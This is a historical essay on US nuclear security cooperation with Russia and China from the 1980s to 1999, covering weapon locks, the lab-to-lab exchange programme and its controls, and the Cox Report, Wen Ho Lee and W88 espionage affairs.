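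The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weak reason for refusing to share weapon locks with China. It forbids the recognised nuclear powers to give anyone nuclear weapons or control of them, or to help a state without nuclear weapons make or acquire them. A lock is not a weapon, and the treaty counts China as a nuclear power because it tested its first bomb in 1964. A cautious lawyer might have argued that a better lock would give China more control over its weapons, but the treaty was meant to stop new countries from getting the bomb.

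It is also uncertain whether anyone gave this reason in 1982. In his 2005 interview, Agnew recalled suggesting that the United States help China, but he connected the treaty to a different conversation. In the summer of 2005, he had asked Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons programme, about sharing the technology with India and Pakistan. Brooks told him that the department's lawyers had ruled it out under the treaty. The treaty is a better reason for refusing those two countries than for refusing China, because it treats them as non-nuclear states even though they have nuclear weapons. Agnew may have later confused the two refusals, or the department may have given the same reason both times.

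American officials could have had other reasons to refuse. An engineer who went beyond the general idea might have disclosed Restricted Data. Agnew also said that the Chinese really wanted to know about the Mark 12A, an American missile warhead with twice the explosive yield for the same weight. A counterintelligence officer would therefore have expected questions about the lock to lead to questions about the warhead.

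### The laboratories and Russia's bomb material

Much larger exchanges began in 1992, when American and Russian weapons laboratories started working together directly. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies quotes Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of the VNIITF weapons laboratory, who considered the joint nuclear tests of 1988 the key to all later cooperation because the two sides had built trust step by step.

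Most of the work concerned bomb material, which coded locks can't protect. Kenneth Luongo, who ran the Energy Department's arms control office from 1994 to 1997, described the problem in the Arms Control Association's *Don't Let Furor From Cox Report Undermine U.S.-Russian Cooperation*. Russia had about 650 tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside weapons, in 300 to 400 buildings at some 40 locations. Its nuclear weapons complex employed about 127,000 people in ten closed cities, and officials had declared 30,000 to 50,000 of them surplus. Many workers were paid months late. Smugglers had already tried to take weapons-grade material out of Russian facilities, and several countries were looking for Russian scientists.

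To protect a building full of plutonium, engineers have to work out how a thief would get in and how much material should be there. American specialists who helped would learn where the guards were weak and perhaps how much plutonium the building held, which would be useful to an intelligence service. Russian officials who opposed the cooperation believed it was a cover for American spying, and by 1999 they had succeeded in restricting it. They were probably wrong about its main purpose, but they had some grounds for suspicion, because the Pentagon draft of 1991 had listed intelligence gathering as an aim of a closely related dialogue.

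#### The 1994 agreement

In 1994 the two governments agreed on exchanges about the safety and security of warheads, under a programme known as WSSX. This was the most delicate subject, since warhead designs are Restricted Data. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Technical Cooperation* (2005), a chapter of a report by a joint committee of American and Russian experts, gives examples that mostly concern technology outside the warhead. They include detecting radiation and high explosives, building containers that can withstand an explosion, and limiting the harm from a device that scatters radioactive material. By then the two sides were presenting much of this work as counterterrorism, and both could use it without asking what was inside the other's weapons.

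#### Results and losses

Luongo estimated that by 2000 the cooperation would have secured close to 100 tons of Russian material outside weapons. Even at 25 kilograms a bomb, a common planning figure for highly enriched uranium, that would be enough for about 4,000 bombs, but it was less than a sixth of all such material in Russia. If securing most of it took the six years from 1994, securing the remaining 550 tons at the same pace would have taken more than 30 years.

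Other programmes tried to keep Russian specialists from selling their skills. The United States, Russia, Japan and the European Union founded a centre for this purpose in 1992. By the end of 2003, it had paid for civilian research by more than 58,000 scientists at 765 institutes, according to the National Research Council. That figure doesn't measure how many of them would otherwise have worked for a foreign weapons programme.

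Luongo wrote in 1999 that no public official report had accused visiting Russian scientists of obtaining American weapons secrets while on official business at the laboratories, and that nearly all of them had stayed in unclassified areas. This is only partly reassuring, because Luongo had helped to run the cooperation and was defending it against Congress, and his statement doesn't cover what visitors learned away from the laboratories. GAO had also found that background checks on Russian visitors were patchy. There is no documented loss of American secrets through this programme, but it is unclear whether anyone was in a position to notice one.

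The programme became less attractive to scientists as it grew. American specialists told the joint committee that their assignments had become "numbingly bureaucratic" project management, and many left at the first opportunity. The Russians said they had little say in defining projects and could hardly change one once it had begun. The committee thought scientific cooperation had seldom worked well since a creative burst in the early 1990s. Two agreements that provided legal support for the work, signed in 1990 and 1993, had expired by the time the committee reported.

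### Ideas, know-how and politics

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that help with simple safety devices was easier to give than help with complex systems. In his account, a state can share a simple device as an idea, because the rival's engineers can work out the details. A complex system requires close contact, because much of what its builders know is tacit, meaning they learned it by doing the work and can't easily write it down.

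In China, Agnew's hosts, who collected every American publication they could get, asked him for the formula for "skinny steel". He told them there was no such thing. They then showed him a laboratory bulletin about the Nevada Test Site that mentioned a "skinny steel tower", and he realised they had thought "skinny" described the steel rather than the tower. A visit to the site would have corrected the mistake, but it would also have shown them much more than the tower.

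There are two other explanations besides Ding's. One is that governments weigh the political risk of helping, so they help rivals when relations are good and refuse when voters or legislators would object. The other is that they weigh the risk of proliferation, so they help established nuclear powers and refuse newer ones.

| Country | Help at issue | Relations with Washington | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
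| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea of a coded lock | Very hostile | Shared |
| China, 1982 | Help with coded locks | Fairly friendly | Refused |
| Russia, from 1992 | Protecting and accounting for bomb material | Friendly at first | Shared on a large scale |
| India and Pakistan, by 2005 | Help with coded locks | Fairly friendly | Refused |

Political cost explains the first two cases poorly. Washington told Moscow about the locks during some of the worst years of the Cold War, then turned down China when US-China relations were good. A defender of this explanation could reply that a government takes little political risk by mentioning an unclassified idea, even to an enemy. That is a good reply, but a defender who makes it accepts most of Ding's point.

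Proliferation risk best explains US reluctance to help India and Pakistan with locks for their nuclear weapons. Helping could have looked like accepting them as nuclear powers, and might have encouraged other countries to build a bomb first and ask for help later. The risk doesn't explain the refusal to help China, which had been a nuclear power for 18 years.

Ding's argument can explain the Chinese case, but not easily. The Chinese asked for PALs, so they already had the idea and presumably wanted the engineering. That would have required American and Chinese weapons engineers to work together, and in 1982 they had no official programme for doing so. But Agnew compared the lock to a home alarm or a cash machine. If it was that simple, a short explanation would have been enough for China's engineers, and Washington must have had some other reason for withholding it.

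The Russian case offers better evidence because political conditions and technical contact changed at different times. Congress began paying for nuclear security work in the former Soviet Union in 1991, when relations were already good. But according to Luongo, little happened on many of the problems while only governments could talk to each other. He dates the major progress on Russian bomb material to 1994–98, after the laboratories had begun working together intensively, and says it took hundreds of visits. Contact may not explain all the progress, since new programmes often start slowly. However, the National Research Council committee's complaints also suggest that contact mattered. When experienced people left, the programmes lost knowledge and working relationships that paperwork could not replace.

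Politics could still interrupt that contact. In May 1999 the Cox Committee published its report on Chinese espionage, and within weeks the tighter rules had affected Russians too. One laboratory withdrew its invitation to a senior Russian scientist who had no intelligence ties. Another laboratory's Washington office turned away a Russian officer, and delays over background checks forced a major meeting to be postponed. Neither the technology nor Russia's need for better security at its nuclear sites had changed. Ding's argument is therefore more useful for predicting what kind of contact a safety project will need than whether a government will allow it.

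## The US-China laboratory programme and its controls, 1978-1998

Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, arranged most of the early contacts between the American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories. On 10 and 11 July 1978 he visited Los Alamos as one of 12 Chinese scientists on a tour of six American laboratories. The group was most interested in nuclear physics, fusion and lasers. Yang gave a talk there on the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. He already had a friend at Los Alamos, the theorist Ray Nix, and both had worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964.

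According to Hecker, few people even in China knew much about Yang's links with the weapons programme until a magazine published his obituary in 2022. Qian Sanqiang, one of the programme's founders, had tried to recruit him in 1960. Fudan was reluctant to let him go, and Qian later nominated him for the Copenhagen fellowship instead. Yang worked at the Lop Nur test site and took part in a nuclear test in 1984. An indices check in 1978 would probably have identified him, correctly, as a university physicist. Nothing in Hecker's account suggests that he stole secrets.

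In January 1979, at a banquet in Washington, Harold Agnew talked with a Chinese physicist he knew as K. C. Wang. When Wang asked about his interests, Agnew said "defense science". Agnew did not know that this was Wang Ganchang, who had led the experimental work on China's first atomic bomb, though Wang presumably knew that Agnew ran Los Alamos. The conversation led to an invitation from Yang to visit China.

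Hecker's account seems to date Agnew's trip to Lop Nur to both 1980 and 1982, but the dates make sense if Agnew made two trips to China. In 1980 Agnew, then head of the company General Atomics, spoke at Fudan on his way to a conference in Japan. Yang invited him back, and Agnew accepted on condition that he could see the test site. In 1982 he became the first Westerner to visit it, and he brought home the rock cores.

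Yang also got to know people at Los Alamos who were likely to reach senior posts. George Keyworth, who led the physics division, met Chinese weapons scientists through Yang in 1980 and became President Reagan's science adviser the next year. John Browne, who succeeded Keyworth in the division, toured several Chinese weapons sites in 1985 and later became the laboratory's director. A counterintelligence officer might see this as the patient cultivation of targets, though ambitious professors in any country build contacts in much the same way.

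In June 1988 Yang brought five scientists to Los Alamos from the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons. He then invited John Hopkins, who led the Los Alamos weapons programme, to Lop Nur. The killings around Tiananmen Square delayed the trip until June 1990. Hopkins went with his wife Adele, a chemist at the laboratory, and with Terry Hawkins, Danny Stillman and Robert Daniel. The Chinese knew that these last three had intelligence ties. The group visited Lop Nur and several CAEP sites, including its main base at Mianyang in Sichuan.

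### What each side sought and learned

Marco Di Capua, a Livermore scientist who took part in the later exchanges, writes in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) that the contacts of the 1980s had no specific focus beyond learning about a Chinese weapons programme the Americans hardly knew. The programme's founders, many of whom had trained in the West, were handing over to scientists trained in China and Russia. American analysts did not know who the new scientists were.

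Stillman did more than anyone to find out. *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll 2001) reports that Stillman made nine trips to China between 1990 and 1999, visited nearly all its secret weapons facilities and collected the names of more than 2,000 scientists who worked there. He also took photographs and recorded histories of the programme from its leading figures. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China’s dangerous nuclear game* counts at least ten visits, but through 2001. Stillman's hosts had authorised all this, yet the US government blocked his memoir. It may have wanted to hide how much it knew, which was apparently also why it classified its translations of the Soviet manuals in 1988.

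The Chinese may have had good reason to be so open with an intelligence analyst. A country with a small arsenal is safer if its rival believes that its weapons work, and the United States would believe its own expert more readily than a Chinese announcement. This is a guess about Chinese motives, but it fits what they chose to show.

The Americans also learned about weaknesses, and could use this knowledge to offer help or to plan an attack. By May 1994 Los Alamos had concluded from its conversations that China kept its weapons safe mainly by handling them carefully. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, the assurance that a warhead will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if an accident sets off its high explosive at a single point. They also seemed to lack insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident.

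Hecker thinks that China was less interested in particular weapon designs than in how American laboratories worked. A country that can run a good laboratory can keep producing new designs as old ones go out of date. As evidence, he notes that CAEP later recruited scientists trained in the West, built research facilities much like the American ones and opened its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students at the end of 2021. This is suggestive, but Hecker is inferring a motive from results, and he wants to correct the American belief that China's success came from theft.

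In October 1981 Louis Rosen, who ran the accelerator for basic physics at Los Alamos, was touring China for four weeks as a guest when Vice Premier Fang Yi asked him how he would bring Chinese science level with the West. Rosen said he would send hundreds of the brightest young scientists abroad each year, for at least a year, so that they absorbed the society as well as the physics. Fang asked whether Rosen would take some of them. Rosen realised that this was the main reason for the invitation, and he persuaded Washington to agree. One early visitor, Sun Zuxun, later led the group that built China's system for keeping track of nuclear material.

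Agnew's hosts, however, had wanted to know about a particular American warhead, so China was probably after both weapon designs and knowledge of how American scientists worked. American security rules mainly protected designs. A physicist who spent a year at Rosen's accelerator could learn how Americans plan an experiment or criticise a senior colleague's calculation, and no escort could have prevented that.

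### "No mixing"

Early in 1994 the two sides began turning these visits into a programme. In February Yang brought General Qian Shaojun of China's defence science commission, the weapons scientist Hu Side and three others to the American weapons laboratories. In March Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, made his first trip to China. He had been working with Russian laboratories for two years and feared that China's bomb material might be as badly protected as Russia's. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy (CIAE), a civilian research centre near Beijing, he found that security was lax or absent.

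On 22 May Yang sent Hecker a fax about his next visit. If Hecker came as a scientist, he could deal with Hu Side, who had just become head of CAEP. If he came as an official, he had to contact the defence science commission in Beijing. Yang added "no mixing" and said he did not want to be involved.

The advice had a practical basis. Hecker found that CAEP's director could approve foreign visits and scientific collaborations himself, but needed permission from above if foreign officials took part. A purely scientific visit was therefore quicker to arrange, and neither government had to defend it as policy. It also spared scientists questions that only a diplomat had authority to answer.

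Hecker went to Mianyang as a scientist in the first week of October 1994, with four colleagues. One of them was Hawkins from the 1990 group, so the visit involved some intelligence interests. The Chinese were candid about their work and even about Tiananmen Square. They said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer before a test ban took effect.

On 7 October, during the visit, CAEP tested a bomb at Lop Nur. Hecker knew nothing about it, although his host was CAEP's director. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose 2025 book Hecker cites, writes that the test demonstrated the principles of a more advanced warhead, a step towards missiles that carry several warheads each. According to Zhang, the Chinese did not claim to have demonstrated insensitive explosives until July 1996. The hosts' statements about safety were therefore true of at most part of their test series.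 They left out the part that mattered most to the United States, and frank and friendly conversation can make such an omission harder to notice.

### Six agencies and three laboratories

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, asked the Energy Department by letter to establish contacts between its weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) dates the programme from this letter. Hecker objects that the programme grew out of more than a decade of visits, and that the laboratories had already sent Washington their own proposals. The letter did settle the programme's purpose, since Einhorn suggested limiting the work at first to nuclear arms control and nonproliferation. In January 1995 the laboratory directors proposed cooperation on those terms to the China Academy of Engineering Physics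 (CAEP), which accepted.

Participants called it the lab-to-lab programme, meaning direct cooperation between the weapons laboratories of two states. An interagency group of officials from six bodies oversaw it. The State Department chaired the group, and the other members came from the Energy and Defense Departments, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the National Security Council and the White House science office. In 1995 it approved four subjects:

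- protecting nuclear material and accounting for it
- atmospheric science related to nonproliferation
- technology for monitoring nuclear materials and processes
- technical questions about monitoring a ban on nuclear tests.

It later added export controls on nuclear technology. The Energy Department approved each activity in advance.

A steering committee below the officials had one member each from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The members took turns as chair, and only the chair spoke for the laboratories in dealings with China. This made it harder for the Chinese to get from one laboratory what another had refused, or to exploit rivalry among the three. CAEP had its own steering committee, which got its funding and final approval from the defence science commission.

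Prindle calls the programme unofficial because no government officials took part in the exchanges themselves, but she also says it drew its authority from close government oversight on both sides. The programme followed Yang's rule in meetings but almost nowhere else.

Each country paid its own costs, and no American money went to China. In the programme with Russia, by contrast, the United States was paying laboratories that could hardly pay their staff. The State Department was anxious to avoid any charge that Washington was funding Chinese nuclear weapons, and the absence of payments ruled that out. It also kept each side's scientists from depending on the other's money, a dependence that a foreign intelligence service can exploit. But it meant the Americans could not use funding to seek more access.

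The programme was tiny. According to Di Capua, its budget at its peak paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each laboratory, or six in all, and six agencies supervised it. Most Chinese visitors to the laboratories were not part of the programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Secrets, Science Are Volatile Mixture at Los Alamos Lab* reported that about 275 people from China came to Los Alamos in 1998, and that about 100 of them stayed to do unclassified research.

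Di Capua lists seven risks that the organisers saw from the start. Three are predictable: espionage, illegal transfers of technology, and the chance for CAEP to pick out people and technologies to target. The other four are at least partly political, and the organisers guarded against trouble in Washington nearly as much as against Beijing. For example, scientists might discuss a subject before American agencies had agreed on a policy, or confuse negotiations under way elsewhere. A mishap, even an imagined one, could end the programme or a scientist's career.

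### Before, during and after a meeting

Di Capua describes Livermore's precautions in some detail.

| | Chinese visitors at Livermore | Livermore staff in China |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Background checks on the visitors; advice to staff on elicitation | Briefing in person; permission from the US embassy |
| During | Escorts in unclassified areas; no access to classified areas except the director's office | Own interpreters and hotel bookings; travel as a group; English only |
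| After | Review of the visit | Debriefing; report to Washington through the embassy |

The director's office was an exception because a guest of Hu Side's rank would expect the director to receive him there. Clearing the papers from one office is also easier than explaining to a senior visitor why he cannot enter.

The rule about speaking English applied even to Americans who spoke Chinese. Di Capua doesn't give the reason, but colleagues who didn't know Chinese could not have followed a conversation in it or stepped in if someone said too much. An interpreter also gives a scientist time to think before answering. The disadvantage was that Chinese-speaking staff, who could have learned the most over dinner, had to speak English like everyone else.

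Travellers booked their own hotels, which made it harder for the hosts to choose the rooms, though the Chinese authorities could presumably bug any hotel. The ambassador could refuse a trip. Embassy officials briefed travellers on Chinese politics, debriefed them, and drafted cables about each visit for a wide readership in Washington. Counterintelligence officers sometimes used the debriefings and reviews to identify places or topics that needed different precautions on later trips. The laboratories paid for this supervision separately from the programme's budget.

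These rules look sensible, but Di Capua was defending his own programme against the Cox Committee, and he describes what the rules required without giving figures on compliance. He says Los Alamos and Sandia had similar arrangements, but in those years both laboratories obtained background checks on only 1 or 2 percent of their Chinese visitors. They may have been stricter with the few who came for this programme, since so many agencies were watching it.

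### The workshops and the demonstration in Beijing

The programme held five major workshops and many smaller meetings in its first two years. In June 1997 scientists from Livermore and Los Alamos began an atmospheric modelling project with CAEP's theoretical institute in Beijing. They wanted to work backwards from radioactive material in the air to the place and size of its release, which helps to detect a secret test. The two sides planned to run their models on sample problems with data from China's weather service, so that they could compare methods without handing over records of their own tests.

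At a workshop in Beijing in August 1997, Los Alamos and Sandia explained to CAEP how American weapons scientists help the government decide which technology to control and which exports to license. Eighteen scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. China issued new nuclear export regulations the same week. Prindle quotes a CAEP representative as saying that, on China's critical weapons technologies, "the government has to listen to us". American officials suspected China of helping Pakistan's nuclear programme, so Chinese weapons scientists who wanted a say in exports were useful to them. The US embassy called the workshop its "only inroad" to the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

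Explaining export controls carries its own risk, because a list of controlled items also reveals what a bomb programme needs. This risk was small with CAEP, which had been building bombs for more than 30 years.

The largest project was a demonstration of how to protect nuclear material, held at CIAE's safeguards laboratory about 45 kilometres from Beijing. It much more likely took place in July 1998 than in June, the date Hecker gave in 2026. Di Capua dates the dedication to 21 July, and Prindle, writing beforehand, expected it that month. President Clinton's Beijing summit was in June, which may explain Hecker's date.

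The two sides fitted out a vault-like room containing real nuclear material. Sensors monitored the room and controlled who entered, and a computer displayed any alarm. Neutron counters measured the material. Uranium gives off far fewer neutrons than plutonium, so one of the instruments fired neutrons into the uranium and counted the fissions they caused. Software kept account of the material so that staff could notice if some had gone missing, because guards alone may not catch an employee who carries out a little at a time.

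The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the neutron counters, while the Americans supplied the sensors, the alarm computer and the software. China therefore did not have to put an American detector next to its material, though it accepted American software for the measurements. American and Chinese scientists also wrote a guide to the technology together, in both languages.

Because the demonstration took place at a civilian institute, CAEP's staff could study the equipment without admitting Americans to a weapons site, but the Americans could not see whether CAEP installed anything like it. Hecker believes that these contacts and later work with civilian institutes greatly improved security at all China's nuclear sites. He also says in the same essay that it is uncertain how much the defence side adopted, because the direct connection was lost, and this statement is easier to defend.

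### A seismic study that China declined

In 1996 the Americans proposed jointly analysing seismic records of mining in both countries. Mines regularly set off explosions, and the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban would need to recognise them. CAEP said the work was outside its responsibilities. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, declined because the study might inadvertently reveal information that foreigners could use to work out the yields of past tests.

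This was a reasonable fear. Seismologists often relate a test's magnitude m to its yield Y in kilotons with a formula of this kind:

m = a + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

The constant a depends on the geology. Suppose a foreign station records a Chinese test at magnitude 5.0, and analysts are unsure whether a is 4.05 or 4.45. The first value gives a yield of 18.5 kilotons and the second gives 5.4. Anyone who determines the correct value of a can use old records to correct the yield estimate for every earlier test at the site.

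Mining blasts could help because a mine's operators know how much explosive they used. If the Chinese supplied that figure with recordings from nearby stations, American analysts could work out how quickly the seismic waves weakened as they crossed the region. Data from a mine far from Lop Nur would have been less useful, and mining charges are small and often go off in sequence, so the gain might have been modest. But the Americans already had Agnew's rock cores and visitors' observations of the tunnels' depth. The Northwest Institute could not know how close the Americans were to a good estimate, or what one more set of data would add.

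The institute protected itself by turning down one project. It lost very little by doing so, and the rest of the programme went on. As of June 1998, China's military authorities had still not allowed the institute to take part in any joint work.

### Whether Washington controlled too much

Hecker complains that the programme lost contact with weapons scientists because it was tightly controlled. In October 1994 his Chinese hosts had listed subjects for cooperation, including shock waves, computational physics, laser fusion and the security of nuclear material. He wanted to begin with basic science, because he thought it the best way to build trust, and he also recommended work on weapon safety. But the State Department limited the programme to arms control and nonproliferation. The Energy Department then brought in more of its own laboratories, and the Chinese added their civilian institutes.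 The Los Alamos scientists could not follow up on the research they had discussed in Mianyang.

The approved subjects left out nearly everyone at CAEP. In 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on the security of nuclear material and related matters. The rest, including the people Stillman and Hopkins had met in 1990, worked on the weapons and the science behind them.

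There is nonetheless a good case for the restrictions. China had carried out fewer than 50 nuclear tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, so its scientists had more to learn from a free discussion of weapons physics than the Americans did. Hecker later told his colleagues to expect this. Research on shock waves, computation and laser fusion is basic science, but a laboratory also needs it to maintain and improve its warheads once it can no longer test them. If China mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories worked, as Hecker believes, it would have learned that very well from years of joint research. Officials also worried about China's possible links with the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea, because knowledge that reached CAEP might be passed on to them.

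CAEP later built up its research without American partners, so the restrictions did not stop it, though they may have slowed it down. The restrictions on subjects therefore seem justified given what officials knew in 1994. The amount of supervision is harder to defend, since six agencies oversaw the equivalent of six scientists. Some contact was also lost for reasons unrelated to security. The Energy Department could have left its other laboratories out, and China chose to bring in civilian institutes. The two sides still had some contact, as Stillman kept visiting weapons sites throughout these years.

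Hecker had hoped that success in the permitted subjects would open up the others, and by late 1998 there were small signs of this. The joint steering committee chose several projects for the coming years, including a paper rehearsal of an on-site inspection under the test ban and using one of the Beijing techniques at a Chinese fuel plant. It also planned work on seismic verification with the Northwest Institute, which had refused the mining study two years earlier.

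## The Cox Report and the end of the US-China programme

In January 1999 the White House released some conclusions of a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox. The committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs and suggested that Chinese visits to the weapons laboratories had helped. In February Chinese agencies told their American partners that the test-ban work planned a few months earlier would have to wait for a better time, and it never began.

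During the scandal, people confused three claims: that China had obtained classified warhead data, that the data came from the laboratories, and that China got it through the exchange programme. The evidence is good for the first claim but much weaker for the other two.

### The walk-in and the W88

In 1995 a walk-in, or unsolicited source, approached the CIA with Chinese documents, at an office in Taiwan according to Hecker. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the affair last updated in 2006, says that one secret Chinese document from 1988 contained design information on the W88 and technical information on five other American warheads. The W88 is a compact hydrogen bomb, and each Trident II submarine missile carries several. American analysts already suspected from China's recent nuclear tests that it had acquired American designs.

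The Cox Committee later revealed that Chinese intelligence had directed the walk-in, but nobody has explained why. China may have wanted the United States to respect its weapons, start a disruptive spy hunt, or distrust Chinese students so that they would go home. It may simply have blundered, and some people suspected that a rival of China had planted the papers. But if the document contained classified American data, China had that data, whatever its reason for showing it.

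### The search for a source

Notra Trulock, the Energy Department's counterintelligence chief, was convinced that China had obtained the data by spying on poorly guarded laboratories. The department began an inquiry, and the FBI opened its own investigation in September 1995. Investigators looked for a leak that had occurred at Los Alamos between 1984 and 1988 and settled on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born physicist there, although the department's inquiry had named ten other possible suspects. The FBI had only one or two agents on the case in 1996, but 40 by mid-1999.

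Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor who later reviewed the investigation, found that the Energy Department had made misleading statements about Lee in a 1995 report. He thought the FBI had spent years investigating the wrong crime.

Meanwhile, in a separate investigation, Peter Lee admitted in December 1997 that he had given classified information to Chinese weapons scientists during a visit in January 1985. Lee had worked on lasers at Los Alamos, and the information concerned their use to simulate thermonuclear explosions. He also admitted failing to disclose lectures he gave in China in May 1997 about tracking submarines by radar. He had discussed the subject at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM), CAEP's theoretical institute in Beijing, a month before the institute began its atmospheric modelling project with Livermore and Los Alamos.

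Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, partly because the government had declassified the laser information in 1993 and the Navy did not want its radar discussed in court. He got a year in a halfway house. His lawyer said he had wanted to help Chinese scientists and improve his standing in China. If that was his motive, a counterintelligence officer looking for disloyalty would probably have missed him.

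### Wen Ho Lee

Lee wrote computer codes that simulate thermonuclear explosions. The FBI had noticed him in 1982, when he telephoned a Livermore scientist it suspected of giving China secrets about the neutron bomb. Lee then helped the FBI with that case and passed a polygraph in 1984. From 1985 to 1991 his wife Sylvia reportedly informed the FBI about Chinese visitors to Los Alamos.

In December 1998 the Energy Department gave Lee another polygraph. By his own account, he then described a visit to IAPCM in June 1988, approved by the laboratory, during which two Chinese weapons scientists came to his hotel room and asked about the points at which the explosive in a warhead detonates. One was Hu Side, who later ran CAEP and worked with the Americans on the exchange programme. Lee said he had told them he did not know the answer and did not want to discuss the subject. He had left the episode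 out of his trip report because he was afraid of getting into trouble. Debriefings are meant to catch such approaches, but they work poorly if travellers expect to be punished for reporting them.

The investigation was slow as well as narrow. In August 1997 the Justice Department turned down a request to wiretap Lee, partly because the FBI had not ruled out other suspects. That month the FBI's director told the Energy Department that it no longer needed to leave Lee in place for the sake of the case. The department kept him in the weapons design division for another 16 months. Lee had signed a waiver in 1995 that allowed the laboratory to examine his computer use, but a counterintelligence official missed the waiver in the files.

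When agents finally looked at Wen Ho Lee's office computers in March 1999, they found that he had moved large amounts of weapons code to an unsecured system. He had also copied files onto ten tapes, seven of which were missing. He made the tenth in 1997, when the FBI had been investigating him for more than a year.

On 7 March agents falsely told Lee that he had failed the December polygraph, and threatened him with execution. Los Alamos fired him the next day. That December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data, none of which accused him of passing it to anyone. He spent nine months in solitary confinement without bail.

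The case against Lee then collapsed. When he copied the files, the laboratory categorised them as "Protect As Restricted Data", a label for large volumes of changing scientific data that nobody had yet reviewed line by line. Officials gave them a higher classification only after firing him. John Richter, a weapons expert, testified that 99 percent of the information was public. An FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee. On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and Judge James Parker released him with an apology.

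Lee said the tapes were backups and that he had thrown them away. Agents dug through a landfill but didn't find them. There is no public evidence that anyone else received the files, but copying them was a serious breach. Hecker, who objects strongly to how the press and politicians handled the affair, calls Lee's violations egregious.

### How much the data helped China

The Cox Committee had begun in 1998 by investigating satellite launches. It took up the laboratories only that October and spent about four months on nuclear weapons. Its members approved the report unanimously, and the public version appeared on 25 May 1999. (One Democratic member, John Spratt, later published a statement that disagreed with many of the main conclusions.)

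By then two other groups had reviewed the same losses. In April the CIA's director, George Tenet, had released the findings of a damage assessment by the intelligence agencies and experts from the laboratories. An outside panel under a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, had checked the assessment and agreed with it. The best-known criticism came from Stanford in December. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues 1999) examined the committee's claims. It included Di Capua's defence of the exchange programme, and Panofsky, the former head of the National Academy's arms control committee, wrote about the warheads.

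| | Cox Committee | Damage assessment and Jeremiah panel | Panofsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| What China obtained | Classified information on seven warheads | Basic design information on several re-entry vehicles; blueprints uncertain | Perhaps some classified W88 data |
| Effect on Chinese designs | Information on a par with America's | Probably faster progress | Impossible to judge |
| Effect on the balance of forces | A credible threat in a regional crisis | No new weapons deployed so far | Very small |

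The damage assessment said that espionage had helped China follow promising lines of design and avoid poor ones. This can be valuable even without blueprints. Suppose designers have five possible approaches, only one works, and each takes two nuclear tests to try. If they choose at random, they will try two failures on average before finding the right one. A hint that identifies it saves them an average of four tests, a lot for a country that has carried out about 46.

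The Jeremiah panel thought China had more likely used American information to improve its own designs than to copy American warheads. Hecker finds support for this in Hui Zhang's 2025 history of Chinese testing. Zhang counts seven tests between 1992 and 1996, two of them fired simultaneously, and describes a systematic effort to make warheads lighter, smaller and safer before the test ban. Chinese scientists had given Danny Stillman a similar account. They said they began working on small warheads in the 1970s, lacked the computers to succeed, and first got one to work in September 1992.

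Zhang's history is strong evidence that China did its own engineering, but much weaker evidence of where the ideas came from, because designers who had stolen a useful hint would still have needed a careful series of tests. The 1992 success is consistent both with twenty years of independent work and with help from data obtained by 1988. Hecker concedes that nobody can tell from public information how much China gained.

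Panofsky went further and argued that even the worst case would not matter much militarily. Small warheads would let China put several on one missile, but he calculated that this would reduce the total damage. The area that a bomb devastates grows roughly with its yield to the power of two-thirds. Compare one 4-megaton warhead with three of 0.3 megatons:

4^(2/3) ≈ 2.5, while 3 × 0.3^(2/3) ≈ 1.3.

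The three small bombs devastate about half the area, but they threaten three targets. Panofsky thought the main benefit to China would be mobile missiles, which he considered stabilising because they are harder to destroy.

This part of his argument has held up poorly. He expected China's force of about 20 long-range missiles to no more than double within a decade, and doubted that it could field new warheads without testing. But China had tested its new designs before the ban. Its arsenal has since grown to perhaps 600 weapons, and Hecker says the tests of the 1990s made it possible to put several warheads on one missile.

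Panofsky's criticism of the committee's evidence was stronger. Nicholas Rostow, who had been one of the committee's senior staff, replied that its important findings rested on classified sources that the Stanford group had not seen. That is a fair reply to outsiders, but it doesn't explain why the intelligence agencies, which had access to the classified material, were so much more cautious. A presidential advisory board under former senator Warren Rudman also reviewed the affair and sided with the damage assessment. It rejected both the view that China had learned very little and the view that China had nearly duplicated the W88.

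### Where the data came from

Some laboratory secrets did reach China, since Peter Lee confessed to passing them. The neutron bomb case at Livermore also suggests a leak, though less clearly. The laboratory fired its suspect, but prosecutors never had enough evidence to charge him.

The source of the W88 data is still unknown. Los Alamos designed the warhead, but many people elsewhere in the Energy Department, the Pentagon and their contractors had information about it. By November 1999 the FBI had reportedly traced errors in the Chinese document to one of the organisations that assembled the weapon, possibly the Navy, Lockheed Martin or Sandia. This made the bomb designers at Los Alamos less likely sources, but it did not clear the weapons laboratories altogether, because Sandia is one of them. In 2000, after translators had worked through 13,000 pages of secret Chinese documents, the investigators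 turned to the Pentagon and its contractors. The documents showed that China had acquired more classified information about missiles than about nuclear weapons.

There is hardly any evidence against the exchange programme. It began in 1994, six years after the date on the Chinese document. One report alleged that China had looked for more neutron bomb data in 1995, but the government had no evidence that a weapons laboratory was involved. Peter Lee's undisclosed lectures took place during the programme, but no public account says that he travelled for it.

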